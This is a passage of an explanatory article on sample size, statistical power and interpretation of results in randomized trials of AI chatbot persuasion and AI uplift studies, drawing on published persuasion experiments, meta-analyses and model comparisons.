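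A correlation of 0.8 seems realistic for political opinions measured minutes apart. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which adjusted for first ratings, allow a rough check. Their interval for the effect of personalization extended 0.21 points either side of the estimate. If all of their roughly 91,000 persuasive conversations contributed, half with personalization and half without, an interval that narrow implies a standard deviation of about 16 points after the adjustment. With a raw standard deviation of 25 to 27 points, this implies a correlation of nearly 0.8. If fewer conversations contributed, the implied correlation would be higher.

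Variables beyond the first measurement of the outcome bring only marginal gains, according to the sample size guide from Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit. DiGiuseppe and Robison had planned to let an algorithm select extra variables for the adjustment, but dropped them from the reported models because the gain in precision was so small.

Many actions can't be measured before the trial, because participants haven't yet had the chance to sign the petition or donate the bonus. Researchers have to use weaker predictors instead. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers, they adjusted donations for people's earlier support for the charity, stated willingness to give, age and ideology. A trial of behavior therefore tends to need more people than a trial of opinions, even when the effects are the same size in percentage points.

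**Several conversations per person.** Hackenburg and colleagues collected 16,088 conversations from 4,055 people, about four per person, in the three opinion studies of their comparison of AI and human persuaders. How researchers assign the conditions determines whether four conversations with one person are as informative as one conversation with each of four people.

If each person stays in the same condition across several conversations, those conversations provide partly overlapping information. J-PAL gives the required number of observations as the usual number multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations per person or group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those observations are, from 0 to 1. With four conversations per person and an ICC of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9, so 4,000 conversations provide about as much information as one conversation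 each from 2,100 people. The same formula applies when researchers assign whole school classes or clinics to conditions. With 50 people per group, even an ICC of 0.07 more than quadruples the required number of observations.

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided most of this loss by randomizing each conversation separately, with a new issue each time. A person who gives high ratings to everything then appears in several conditions, so that habit largely cancels out. Their statistical model also included terms for each participant's general tendency and for the number of conversations the participant had already had. Differences between human persuaders could not cancel out in this way, because every conversation with a debater belonged to the debater condition. The 56 debaters held about 18 conversations each, but persuaders of the same type differed so little in skill (a standard deviation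 of about 0.7 points) that the repetition would have raised the required sample size by only a few percent. Using few issues also limits how far a result generalizes, and extra conversations can't make up for that.

**Group sizes.** For a given total, two equal groups give the most precision. If a share P of participants is in one group, the total has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ [4P(1 − P)] to keep the same power. A 70/30 split needs 19% more participants, an 80/20 split 56% more, and a 90/10 split nearly three times as many. A moderate imbalance adds relatively few participants, which is useful when one condition is expensive. J-PAL recommends group sizes in inverse proportion to the square root of the cost per person. If a conversation with a human expert costs four times as much as one with an AI, the AI group should be twice as large.

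Researchers can also put more people into the comparison they care about most. The fundraising study had 1,528 people in the AI condition, 1,019 with the fundraisers and 341 in the control. The estimated difference in donations between AI and fundraisers had a margin of error of ±3.4 percentage points of the £1 bonus, compared with ±4.7 for the difference between AI and control.

**Simulated participants.** Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys as if they were people with a given age, gender or political outlook. These answers, called *silicon samples*, cost almost nothing. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes promising early results, including a study in which GPT-3 approximated the distributions of human survey answers. It also cautions that researchers make many choices, such as the model and the wording of the profile, and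 any of them can change the result. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) warns that silicon samples are often substantially biased when they replace people.

A safer approach keeps the human trial and has the model predict each participant's answer. Researchers then adjust for the prediction as they would for a first rating. A poor prediction leaves more unexplained variance but doesn't bias the estimated effect, because randomization balances the prediction's errors across conditions. The reductions in sample size have been modest so far. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) reports needing up to 20% fewer participants, compared with 64% fewer from a first rating with a correlation of 0.8. Using both methods wouldn't give the sum of the two reductions, because the prediction helps only to the extent that it contains information the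 first rating doesn't.

### What increases the number

In a paid survey, nearly everyone who starts the chat has at least some conversation with the AI, but outside paid surveys many people ignore it. If only a share c of the people offered an AI use it, and the offer does nothing for the rest, the average effect shrinks to c times the effect of use. The required number of participants is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it grows by a factor of 1/c². The trial needs four times as many people if half of them use the AI, and about 35 times as many if 17% do.

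That 17% comes from *Directional AI Advice*, in which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a hospital in China. They offered a random half of certain doctors' patients a medical chatbot to consult before the appointment. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, and it readily recommended diagnostic tests. Offering it reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share of visits with a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

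Dividing these effects by 0.17 gives the estimated effect of using the chatbot, a drop of about 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of about 16 points in tests. These estimates apply only to patients who use a chatbot when offered one. In this trial, these patients were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. The calculation assumes that the offer did not affect patients who ignored it.

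The division adds no precision, because it multiplies the standard error by the same factor as the estimate. Detecting the fall in prescriptions from 87% to 82.4% takes about 960 patients per condition, according to the formula. If every patient had used the chatbot, and use had the same 27-point effect on all of them, 38 per condition would have been enough. Comparing only the users with the control group would not solve the problem, because patients chose whether to use the chatbot.

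Control participants who use an AI on their own dilute the effect in the same way. If a share s of them do, c becomes c − s in J-PAL's formula. For example, if 90% of the treatment group and 40% of the control group use a chatbot for the task, the difference is 0.5, and the trial needs four times as many people as it would with perfect compliance. The required sample may keep growing as more people use AI. An AI can also affect the control group indirectly. In the hospital, doctors might have started to treat all their patients differently after meeting some who had consulted the chatbot. To check for this, the researchers included another group of doctors whose patients had no access to the chatbot, and they found no sign of such a spillover.

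**Inattentive and automated respondents.** A person who clicks through a survey without reading can't be persuaded by it. If 10% of respondents in every condition are like this, the average effect falls by 10% and the required number of participants rises by 23%. If 20% are, the required number rises by 56%. Random answers also increase the spread of ratings and weaken the correlation between the first and second ratings, so the actual increase is larger.

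Researchers therefore screen people out. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) recruited 2,361 people for one study and 1,555 for another. After attention checks, bot checks, eligibility screening and dropout, 1,992 and 1,216 remained, or 84% and 78%. These checks work best before random assignment, when excluding people costs money but can't make the groups different. Respondents who let a language model write their answers are harder to catch, because the answers can look like an attentive person's. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for this reason, though participants could still retype a chatbot's text.

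If 20% of participants drop out before the final question, researchers need to recruit 25% more people than the analysis requires. Dropout that differs between conditions is a more serious problem, because recruiting more people doesn't remove the resulting bias.

Raw dropout counts can mislead when groups differ in size. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 17 people quit while talking with an AI about politics, and 2 quit in a control group that answered written questions. The researchers had planned for 750 people in the AI groups and 250 in the control group, so the dropout rates were roughly 2.3% and 0.8%. Even if everyone who quit was unusual, so few people could hardly change the average.

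Losses were much larger in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of spoken conversations with AI. Of 870 people who passed the first attention check, 186 didn't finish and the researchers excluded another 68, leaving 616 for analysis. A test for differences in dropout between the four conditions gave P = 0.064, and the researchers concluded that dropout was probably unrelated to condition. The test only weakly supports that conclusion, because with about 217 people per condition and a loss of 29%, a comparison of two conditions has 80% power only if their dropout rates differ by at least about 12 percentage points.

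A much smaller difference in dropout can matter. Suppose that in the example trial 95% of the treatment group finish but only 90% of the control group. Researchers can use a method called Lee bounds to calculate how far the extra finishers, who make up about 5% of those remaining in the treatment group, could have distorted the result. They remove the highest 5% or so of that group's ratings and recalculate the effect, then repeat the calculation with the lowest ratings removed instead. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, each removal shifts the group's mean by about 2.8 points. The 6-point estimate becomes a range from about 3 to 9, before allowing for chance. A 5-percentage-point difference in dropout could therefore hide or create most of a 3-point effect, however large the trial.

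Hackenburg and colleagues had to deal with uneven dropout in their comparison of AI and human persuaders. Between 3.5% and 5% of people who had been matched with a partner gave no final answer, and in two of the four studies dropout was lower in the AI and control groups. The Lee bounds for the AI's advantage still stayed above zero. This result was fairly safe because the advantage was several points and dropout was small, but Lee bounds would be much less reassuring for a 1-point difference.

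Long follow-ups need especially large trials, because the effect shrinks and participants drop out. In September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after the original conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues got new opinion ratings from 2,782 people, about two thirds of the original participants. Among those who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. Detecting an effect of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people as detecting one of 12.9. Participants' first ratings probably also help less, since opinions have had months to change for other reasons.

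These adjustments multiply. For a 3-point effect on the example slider, a plan might look like this:

| Assumption | Participants per condition |
|---|---|
| Plain comparison of final ratings | 1,090 |
| Adjust for a first rating with a correlation of 0.8 | 392 |
| 10% of people never use the AI | 484 |
| 10% of respondents are inattentive | 598 |
| 5% drop out, equally in both conditions | 630 |

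Without the first rating, the same plan would take about 1,750 people per condition.

### How large are trials in practice?

Few trials outside political persuasion are this large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with specialists were mostly *uplift studies*, which test whether access to AI makes people better at a task. The median number of participants was 110, or about 55 per condition in a two-group trial. That is enough to detect an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations (13 points on the example slider) or an increase in the rate of success at a task from 50% to 75%. Only three studies had more than 1,000 participants. Six concerned biology or biological risk, where researchers may need people with scarce skills for many hours, and most recruited through partner organizations, social media or personal outreach.

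Research on human-computer interaction often uses even smaller samples. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) found a median of 18 participants in 451 papers from two major conferences between 1994 and 2019. Those papers studied technology for disabled and older people, who can be hard to recruit, so the median for the whole field may be higher.

Some recent studies of AI are similar in size. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to choose items for a shortlist with an AI's help. Half also saw short critiques of the AI's suggestions. The critiques had no statistically significant effect on any of the quantitative measures, but with 12 people per condition, the study had a good chance of detecting only effects larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. The researchers were mainly interested in what people said while they worked, and a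 small sample can be enough for that.

Drosos and colleagues considered having everyone try both versions, which would have removed differences between people from the comparison. They decided against it because someone who had seen the critiques might stay critical afterwards. Persuasion trials have the same problem, since nobody can return to the opinion they held before an argument. This design is more suitable for measuring preferences. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rank replies from several versions of a model side by side, so each person served as their own comparison.

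Studies that last for weeks are difficult to enlarge. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, with or without an AI coach. Activity rose in both groups, with no visible advantage for the coach. The researchers state that they did not design the study to establish significant differences between the groups. Two groups of 27 can detect a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. To detect a difference of 0.3, which would still be worthwhile in a cheap app, they would have needed about 350 people in total.

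*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) studied gender bias in essays that students wrote with an AI's help. It reports that with about 20 essays per gender in each condition, it could detect only differences of at least 0.875 standard deviations. The observed difference with an ordinary AI was 0.22. The researchers calculated that detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 63 essays per gender in each condition, which matches the formula.

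Even large trials don't always start from a sample-size calculation. For their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as budget, time and the survey platform allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader. The interval for the AI's lead over the debaters, from 3.1 to 6.1 points, corresponds to a minimum detectable effect of about 2.1 points. That was small enough for the question they asked, but about twice the 1-point improvement they measured after coaching the debaters.

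## What can be concluded from a trial that is too small?

A statistically significant result from a trial that is too small is some evidence that an effect exists, but it usually overstates how large the effect is. A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, and often with an effect large enough to matter.

### Significant results overstate small effects

A trial with 1,090 people per condition and a standard deviation of 25 points has a standard error of 1.07 points and 80% power to detect a 3-point effect. If the true effect is only 1 point, power is about 15%. An estimate must be at least 2.1 points (1.96 × 1.07) from zero to be significant, so every significant estimate is more than twice as large as the true effect. On average, significant estimates are 2.65 points, about 2.6 times the true effect.

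Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this overstatement a Type M error, for magnitude, and a significant estimate in the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign. Lu, Qiu and Deng, in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*, derive an exact formula for the expected exaggeration. When wrong-sign results are rare, it is close to:

*average significant estimate = true effect + standard error × h ÷ power*

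Here h is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.96 minus the true effect divided by the standard error. In the example, that is 1 + 1.07 × 0.236 ÷ 0.153 = 2.65. The same trial does better or worse depending on the true effect:

| True effect (points) | Power | Average size of significant estimates (points) | Exaggeration | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 3.4 | 1.1 times | almost none |
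| 2 | 46% | 2.9 | 1.5 times | almost none |
| 1 | 15% | 2.65 | 2.6 times | 1% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2.6 | 5.1 times | 10% |

The third column hardly changes. The significant estimates average nearly 3 points whether the true effect is 2 points or half a point, so a reader who sees only a significant result learns little about the size of the effect. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes serious when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors become serious when it falls below about 10%.

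A trial can have thousands of participants and still be too small. Gelman and Carlin discuss a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first (P = 0.015). Most known influences on the sex ratio change it by around 1 percentage point. If attractiveness made a difference of 1 point, statistically significant estimates from a study of this size would overstate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

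These calculations require an assumed true effect. Gelman and Carlin recommend taking it from outside evidence, because a study's own significant estimate is probably inflated. But a sceptic can always assume a tiny effect and conclude that any result is exaggerated. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* therefore recommends reporting either the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could be significant (here 2.1 points), or an estimate adjusted for selection. Lakens (2025), a co-author of that paper, also argues in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* that the sign error adds nothing to the ordinary false-positive rate. Dividing a single result by 2.6 is not a valid correction, because that factor is an average over many trials, and an estimate of 2.2 points is not inflated by the same factor as an estimate of 5.

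A website experiment shows how much a small trial can exaggerate an effect. Rounding the corners of a button was reported in 2023 to raise the share of visits with a click by 55%. The experiment had 919 visits, with about 53 clicks on the rounded button and 32 on the square one (P = 0.037). The 95% interval for the increase ran from 3% to 147%. In *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026), Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large websites with about 2 to 2.9 million users each. Rounded buttons raised clicks by 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

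Before the replications, the team had considered an increase of 2% a realistic target. The original experiment had about a 3% chance of detecting that increase, and a significant estimate would have overstated it by a factor of about 28. Detecting it reliably would have taken about 516,000 users per version. The replications used different websites, two of them in Norway, but Kohavi and colleagues doubt that this could explain a gap of two orders of magnitude. With seven million users, the replications gave a pooled estimate of 0.21% (P = 0.08), so the effect is nowhere near 55%, though it may still be zero.

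### What happens when researchers pool the studies

The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. If the trial with a true effect of 1 point were repeated many times, the average of all the estimates, significant or not, would be 1 point. A meta-analysis (a weighted average of many studies' results) could therefore recover the true effect if researchers published every small trial. When they publish mainly the significant ones, the average is too high. The smallest studies overstate the effect most because their estimates must be largest to reach significance.

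*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a slider with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, with an interval from about −1 to 2. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) had also found no overall difference in 121 experiments, where the AI communicators included virtual assistants and robot journalists.

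Some comparisons favoured the AI and others favoured the humans, so the near-zero average does not mean that the two were about equal in each study. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between the 12 results reflects real differences between studies, a figure known as I².

The researchers also looked for small-study effects, a tendency for smaller studies to report larger effects. On a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its precision, large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. If small studies with disappointing results were never published, one side of the funnel has a gap. Egger's test checks whether the funnel is uneven by fitting a line that predicts the estimates from their standard errors, giving precise studies more weight. A clear slope indicates an uneven funnel. The trim-and-fill method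 removes the most extreme small studies from one side until the plot is balanced and finds the new centre. It then restores those studies, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side, and recalculates the average.

Egger's test gave P = 0.018, a sign of small-study effects, but trim-and-fill added no missing studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low. They attribute the funnel plot's asymmetry mainly to one small comparison with an unusually large effect, from the GPT-4 debates by Salvi and colleagues. They suggest that the effect was large because GPT-4 had personal data about the participants. Chance is a good alternative explanation, since the corrected analysis of those debates left it unclear whether the data helped. The comparison had 300 participants, so only a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations or more could have been significant.

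Twelve estimates are too few to tell which of these explanations is right. *The Effectiveness of Positive Psychology Interventions for Promoting Well-being of Adults*, a psychology review, cites guidance that funnel plots need at least ten studies, and more when the studies differ widely. Here there were seven, and they differed a great deal. *Extreme Heat Exposure and Dementia-Related Mortality* explains, for a medical example, that in such cases an uneven funnel looks the same whether it comes from missing studies or from real differences between studies, and that trim-and-fill is unreliable. Trim-and-fill found no missing studies here, but that is only weak evidence that none are missing.

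There is equally little data to explain why the results differ. No factor was significant on its own. A statistical model that combined the type of AI, the format and the topic accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but it fitted six coefficients to 12 estimates, and Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting. In that model, conversations were more persuasive than single messages by 0.49 standard deviations. But only GPT-4 models appeared in both formats, so that figure depends on a comparison of two studies, one on politics and one on health. The statistical model also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

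The pooled average also depends on which studies are included. Two of the three researchers behind the meta-analysis later helped build an automated system that finds and pools studies. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports the system's results on nearly the same question. The system included eight studies, five of them from the original seven, and extracted 20 estimates. The pooled average was 0.14 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. One of the three added studies did not belong in the analysis because it measured which messages people preferred.

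Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two averages as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20 standard deviations, a tolerance used in earlier work. That tolerance is 5 points on the example slider. The actual gap is 0.12 standard deviations, or about 3 points. This is more than most changes to a chatbot's design add to its effect, and it is enough to change the conclusion from "no clear difference" to "AI is more persuasive".

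Later large trials favour the AI much more clearly. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, the AI was more persuasive than random members of the public by 8.2 points, the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. The intervals for these differences, and for the difference from debaters, all lie above 3 points, while the interval in the 2025 meta-analysis has an upper limit near 2. Both results can be right because the studies tested different things. Seven of the meta-analysis's 12 estimates concerned single messages, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, whereas the later trials used conversations with much newer models that were instructed to argue with facts. When the systems keep changing, an average of past studies is a poor forecast.

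### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Suppose the trial with a standard error of 1.07 produces an estimate of 1 point. The result is not significant, and the 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 3.1. An effect of 2 points fits the data as well as an effect of zero, because both are 1 point from the estimate. Someone who reports that the AI "had no effect" ignores the other values in the interval.

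Two null results from the comparison of AI and human persuaders differ in how much they rule out. Coaching increased the debaters' effect by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Their effect before coaching was 8.3 points, so an improvement of almost a third remains possible. The AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points, but it fell to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and message length. This second result is informative because it rules out a lead close to the original, though neither result excludes a difference of 1 point.

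An equivalence test makes this reasoning formal. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, say 2 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to reject an effect of +2 or more and the other to reject an effect of −2 or less. If they can reject both, they can claim that the effect is smaller than 2 points in either direction. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

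The published figures imply a 90% interval of about −1.4 to 1.3 points for the restricted AI's lead, so it passes an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. The interval for coaching is about −0.3 to 2.3, so coaching fails the same test. With a margin of 1 point, both fail. A failed equivalence test, like an ordinary test that is not significant, leaves open whether an effect exists.

For positive results, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends a minimum-effect test, which checks whether an effect is larger than the smallest one that matters. If that threshold is 2 points, the AI's lead over the canvassers passes, because its interval starts at 4.3. In a very large trial, an effect of 0.3 points could be significantly different from zero and still fail the test.

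The conclusion then depends on the margin, which should be based on how the result will be used. It could be the number of votes that would change an election or the loss of wellbeing that would justify redesigning a product. When no such figure exists, a replication can use a rule described by Kohavi and colleagues, which sets the margin at the effect the original study had 33% power to detect. For the trial with a standard error of 1.07, that is about 1.6 points. If a replication shows that the effect is clearly smaller than this, the original trial was too small to provide good evidence for it, whatever its P value. Researchers also need to set the margin before they see the data, or they can choose one that the result happens to satisfy.

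Ruling out an effect takes about as many people as detecting it. If the true effect is zero and researchers want an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, they need:

*participants per condition = 17.1 × σ² ÷ margin²*

With a standard deviation of 25, a trial needs about 1,190 people per condition for a margin of 3 points and about 10,700 for a margin of 1 point.

Calculating a trial's power from its own estimate does not help to interpret a null result, because that power follows directly from the P value. An estimate exactly at the 5% significance cut-off, for example, always implies power of about 50%. Gelman and Carlin note that people often use such calculations to explain away results that were not significant.

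### A null result with 15 data points

The persuasion trials on petitions found a null result that would matter if it were firmly established. Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions because they are easy to measure. If the chatbots that change opinions most are not the ones that change behaviour most, this research may poorly predict what AI gets people to do.

In the first trial, Hackenburg and colleagues combined five AI models with three kinds of persuasive instructions, which gave 15 conditions. They estimated each condition's effect on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.05 (P = 0.85). They report the effects as uncorrelated and conclude that findings about opinions may generalize poorly to behaviour.

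The trial had 8,000 participants, but the correlation has only 15 data points. The Fisher transformation gives its 95% interval by converting the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], which has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(number of points − 3). With z at 0.05 and a standard error of 0.29, the interval for z runs from −0.52 to 0.62. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.47 to 0.55. The data therefore do not exclude a true correlation of 0.5, which would make opinion effects quite useful for predicting behaviour.

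Unlike the first trial, the second was preregistered for this question. It gave a correlation of 0.18 across eight conditions, with an even wider interval, from −0.60 to 0.79. Combining the two trials gives a range from about −0.37 to 0.51. With 15 conditions, researchers have 80% power only if the true correlation is at least 0.67. For the same power, they would need 29 conditions to detect a correlation of 0.5 and 85 to detect one of 0.3.

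These intervals don't account for the error in each condition's estimated effects, which come from a few hundred people or, in the second trial, about a thousand. This error usually weakens a correlation. If it made up half the variation between conditions in each kind of effect, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.4 on average, which is inside the interval from the first trial. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the same people supplied both outcomes. A condition that by chance received more receptive people could look better on both. Larger groups would reduce both problems but would not add conditions.

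Other results in the same trials support the conclusion better than the correlation does. Across the 15 conditions, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on opinions and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. Even with only 15 points, the intervals for these two figures do not overlap. In the second trial, the instruction to give information about the issue had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on signing. These results are good evidence that ranking chatbots by opinion change can give a different order from ranking them by behaviour, but how closely the two kinds of effect are related in general remains unknown.

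### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

Cohen's default of 80% power treats a false positive as the more serious error, but in safety testing a false negative may be worse. Millions of people may be exposed to a real harm that a trial misses, whereas a trial that wrongly suggests an AI system is harmful delays its developer and deprives users of a useful product for a while.

Suppose researchers test whether an AI system helps novices complete a dangerous task, with 55 people per group, the typical size of the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues examined. In the control group 11 people succeed (20%), and in the AI group 16 do (29%). The difference of 9 percentage points is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 25, so the data are compatible with the system more than doubling the success rate. The researchers could accurately report that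 they found no significant uplift, but that would not be a good reason to call the system safe.

Accepting more false alarms by loosening the significance cut-off can't make up for a shortage of participants. If the AI really raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, this trial has about 23% power at the usual 5% cut-off and 48% at a 20% cut-off. At the looser cut-off, the trial would still miss the harm about half the time, and one harmless system in ten would appear to increase success.

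Another response is to reverse the burden of proof. A developer or regulator could require evidence that any harm is below a stated limit, using one half of an equivalence test, instead of requiring evidence of harm before acting. If the limit is 10 percentage points and the AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. If the limit is 5 points, it needs about 790. A small trial would no longer benefit the developer, because its confidence interval would usually be too wide to rule out harm above the limit. However, the rule would hold back harmless systems whenever a large enough trial is impractical, and someone would have to decide how much added risk is acceptable.

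### Should small studies describe instead of test?

Trials with hundreds of skilled or closely supervised participants are often unaffordable, so many uplift studies have little statistical power. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that power is the wrong goal for such studies. After a pilot with five people per group, they concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense in this setting because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed record of each person's work, with several measures of progress, the number and type of mistakes, and observers' notes on how people use the AI, which they consider as important as the numerical results. They also think the decisions these studies inform do not yet require a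 single yes-or-no answer.

This proposal has merit because a test of success or failure discards most of what happened in the trial. A developer can learn from a handful of participants that an AI's instructions confuse people at a particular step, which a P value would not show. A single observation can also prove that something is possible.

A very small trial can't prove that AI caused a difference between groups. If 60% of people would succeed with or without AI, two groups of five would still differ by at least one success in about three out of four studies. Detailed notes could make such a chance difference more convincing by suggesting a plausible explanation. Significance tests help little with so few people. With five per group, a result is significant only if the groups differ by at least four successes, which would happen about 14% of the time if AI doubled the success rate from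 40% to 80%.

The variation between people that Romero-Severson and colleagues cite is a reason to study more people. Random assignment balances aptitude and motivation on average, but with five people per group, one gifted participant can change the result. Taking more measurements per person helps only a little, because someone who is good at one step is likely to be good at the next.

Their own rule for sample size has the same problem. They suggest that the AI group should be about as large as 1 divided by the probability that a determined person gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group would have at least 100 people, which they say would let researchers observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success. A 95% chance requires about 300 people, and even then researchers need a control group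 to know whether the success would have happened without the AI.

Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are more informative. They propose that several institutions jointly run one or a few large studies to find out exactly where AI helps, then use those findings to design cheaper tests for new models.

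## How can one tell whether one model persuades more than another?

Comparing two models usually takes far more people than showing that each of them persuades, because the difference between their effects is much smaller than either effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2026 study by Chen, Kalla and Le, compared seven models using 19,145 participants. The two issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. In August 2025 the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. In November they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again, and this time each chatbot argued against whatever the participant believed.

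In the November experiment, chats about the minimum wage raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 16.7 percentage points for Claude, 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini and 10.7 for Grok. Each figure has a standard error of 1.4, so all four effects are more than seven standard errors from zero. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini is 0.9 points, which is less than one standard error. Detecting a gap that small would take about 12,000 people per model, whereas detecting Gemini's effect would take about 50. The experiment had about 600 people per model on this issue.

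The 6-point gap between Claude and Grok is clear. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.3 to 8.7. Both models were compared with the same control group, which was about as large as each model's group. Chance differences in the control group therefore affect both estimates equally and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If the two estimates, each with a standard error of 1.4 points, were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.4² + 1.4²), or 2.0 points.

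### Why separate significance tests can't rank models

A model with a statistically significant effect is not necessarily more persuasive than a model without one. Suppose one model has an effect of 3.2 points and another has an effect of 3.0, both with a standard error of 1.6. The first effect is significant (P = 0.046) and the second is not (P = 0.06), but they are nearly identical in size.

The same thing happened in the November results on immigration. When Chen, Kalla and Le combined the chats for and against the tuition policy, GPT-5's estimated effect was 15.8 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 28.9. Claude's was larger, at 19.3 points, but its interval ran from −4.5 to 43.1. Someone who sorted the models by significance would conclude that GPT-5 changes minds about immigration and Claude doesn't.

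The difference between two models can be significant even when their 95% intervals overlap. If the two estimates have equal standard errors, the intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart. But a gap of 2.8 standard errors is enough for significance if the estimates are independent, and about 2 is enough if they share a control group as large as each model's group. On the minimum wage, the intervals for Claude (13.9 to 19.5) and Gemini (10.9 to 16.4) overlap, but the gap between the estimates is 3.1 points, or 2.2 standard errors, which is significant before any correction for the number of comparisons.

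### Two ways to analyze the same gap

Across both issues, the gap between Claude and Grok looks much less certain. The pooled effects are 18.7 points for Claude, with a standard error of 5.1, and 11.8 for Grok, with a standard error of 3.0. Their intervals run from 8.7 to 28.6 and from 5.9 to 17.8. The reason for the wide intervals is visible in the four sets of results that went into the averages:

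| What the chatbot argued | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 | Claude minus Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 | 12.3 |
| Against in-state tuition | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| For a higher minimum wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.0 |

Every model did best when arguing for in-state tuition and worst when arguing against it. The rows also involve different participants, because each chatbot argued for the side that its participant opposed.

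The researchers pooled the rows with a random-effects model, having originally planned a different method. A random-effects model treats the four rows as a sample from a larger population of topics and estimates the average effect over that population. Its standard error is roughly:

*standard error = √[(variance between topics + sampling variance) ÷ number of topics]*

For Claude, the variance between topics is about 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points) and the average sampling variance is about 7. The formula gives a standard error of √(107 ÷ 4), or about 5.2 points. With unlimited participants, the sampling variance would disappear, but the standard error would still be 5.0 points.

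This uncertainty is appropriate for predicting how persuasive Claude would be on a new topic, but not for deciding whether Claude is more persuasive than Grok, because easier topics would have raised both averages. Treating the two pooled estimates as independent ignores this and gives the 6.9-point gap a standard error of 5.9, so the gap appears indistinguishable from zero.

A better method is to subtract Grok's effect from Claude's within each row and average the four gaps. This largely cancels whatever makes a topic easy or hard for both models. The average gap is 6.8 points, with a standard error of 2.1 calculated from the spread of the four gaps. With only four values, a 95% interval has to extend 3.2 standard errors either side instead of 2, so it runs from 0.2 to 13.5 points. This is decent evidence that Claude is more persuasive than Grok, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

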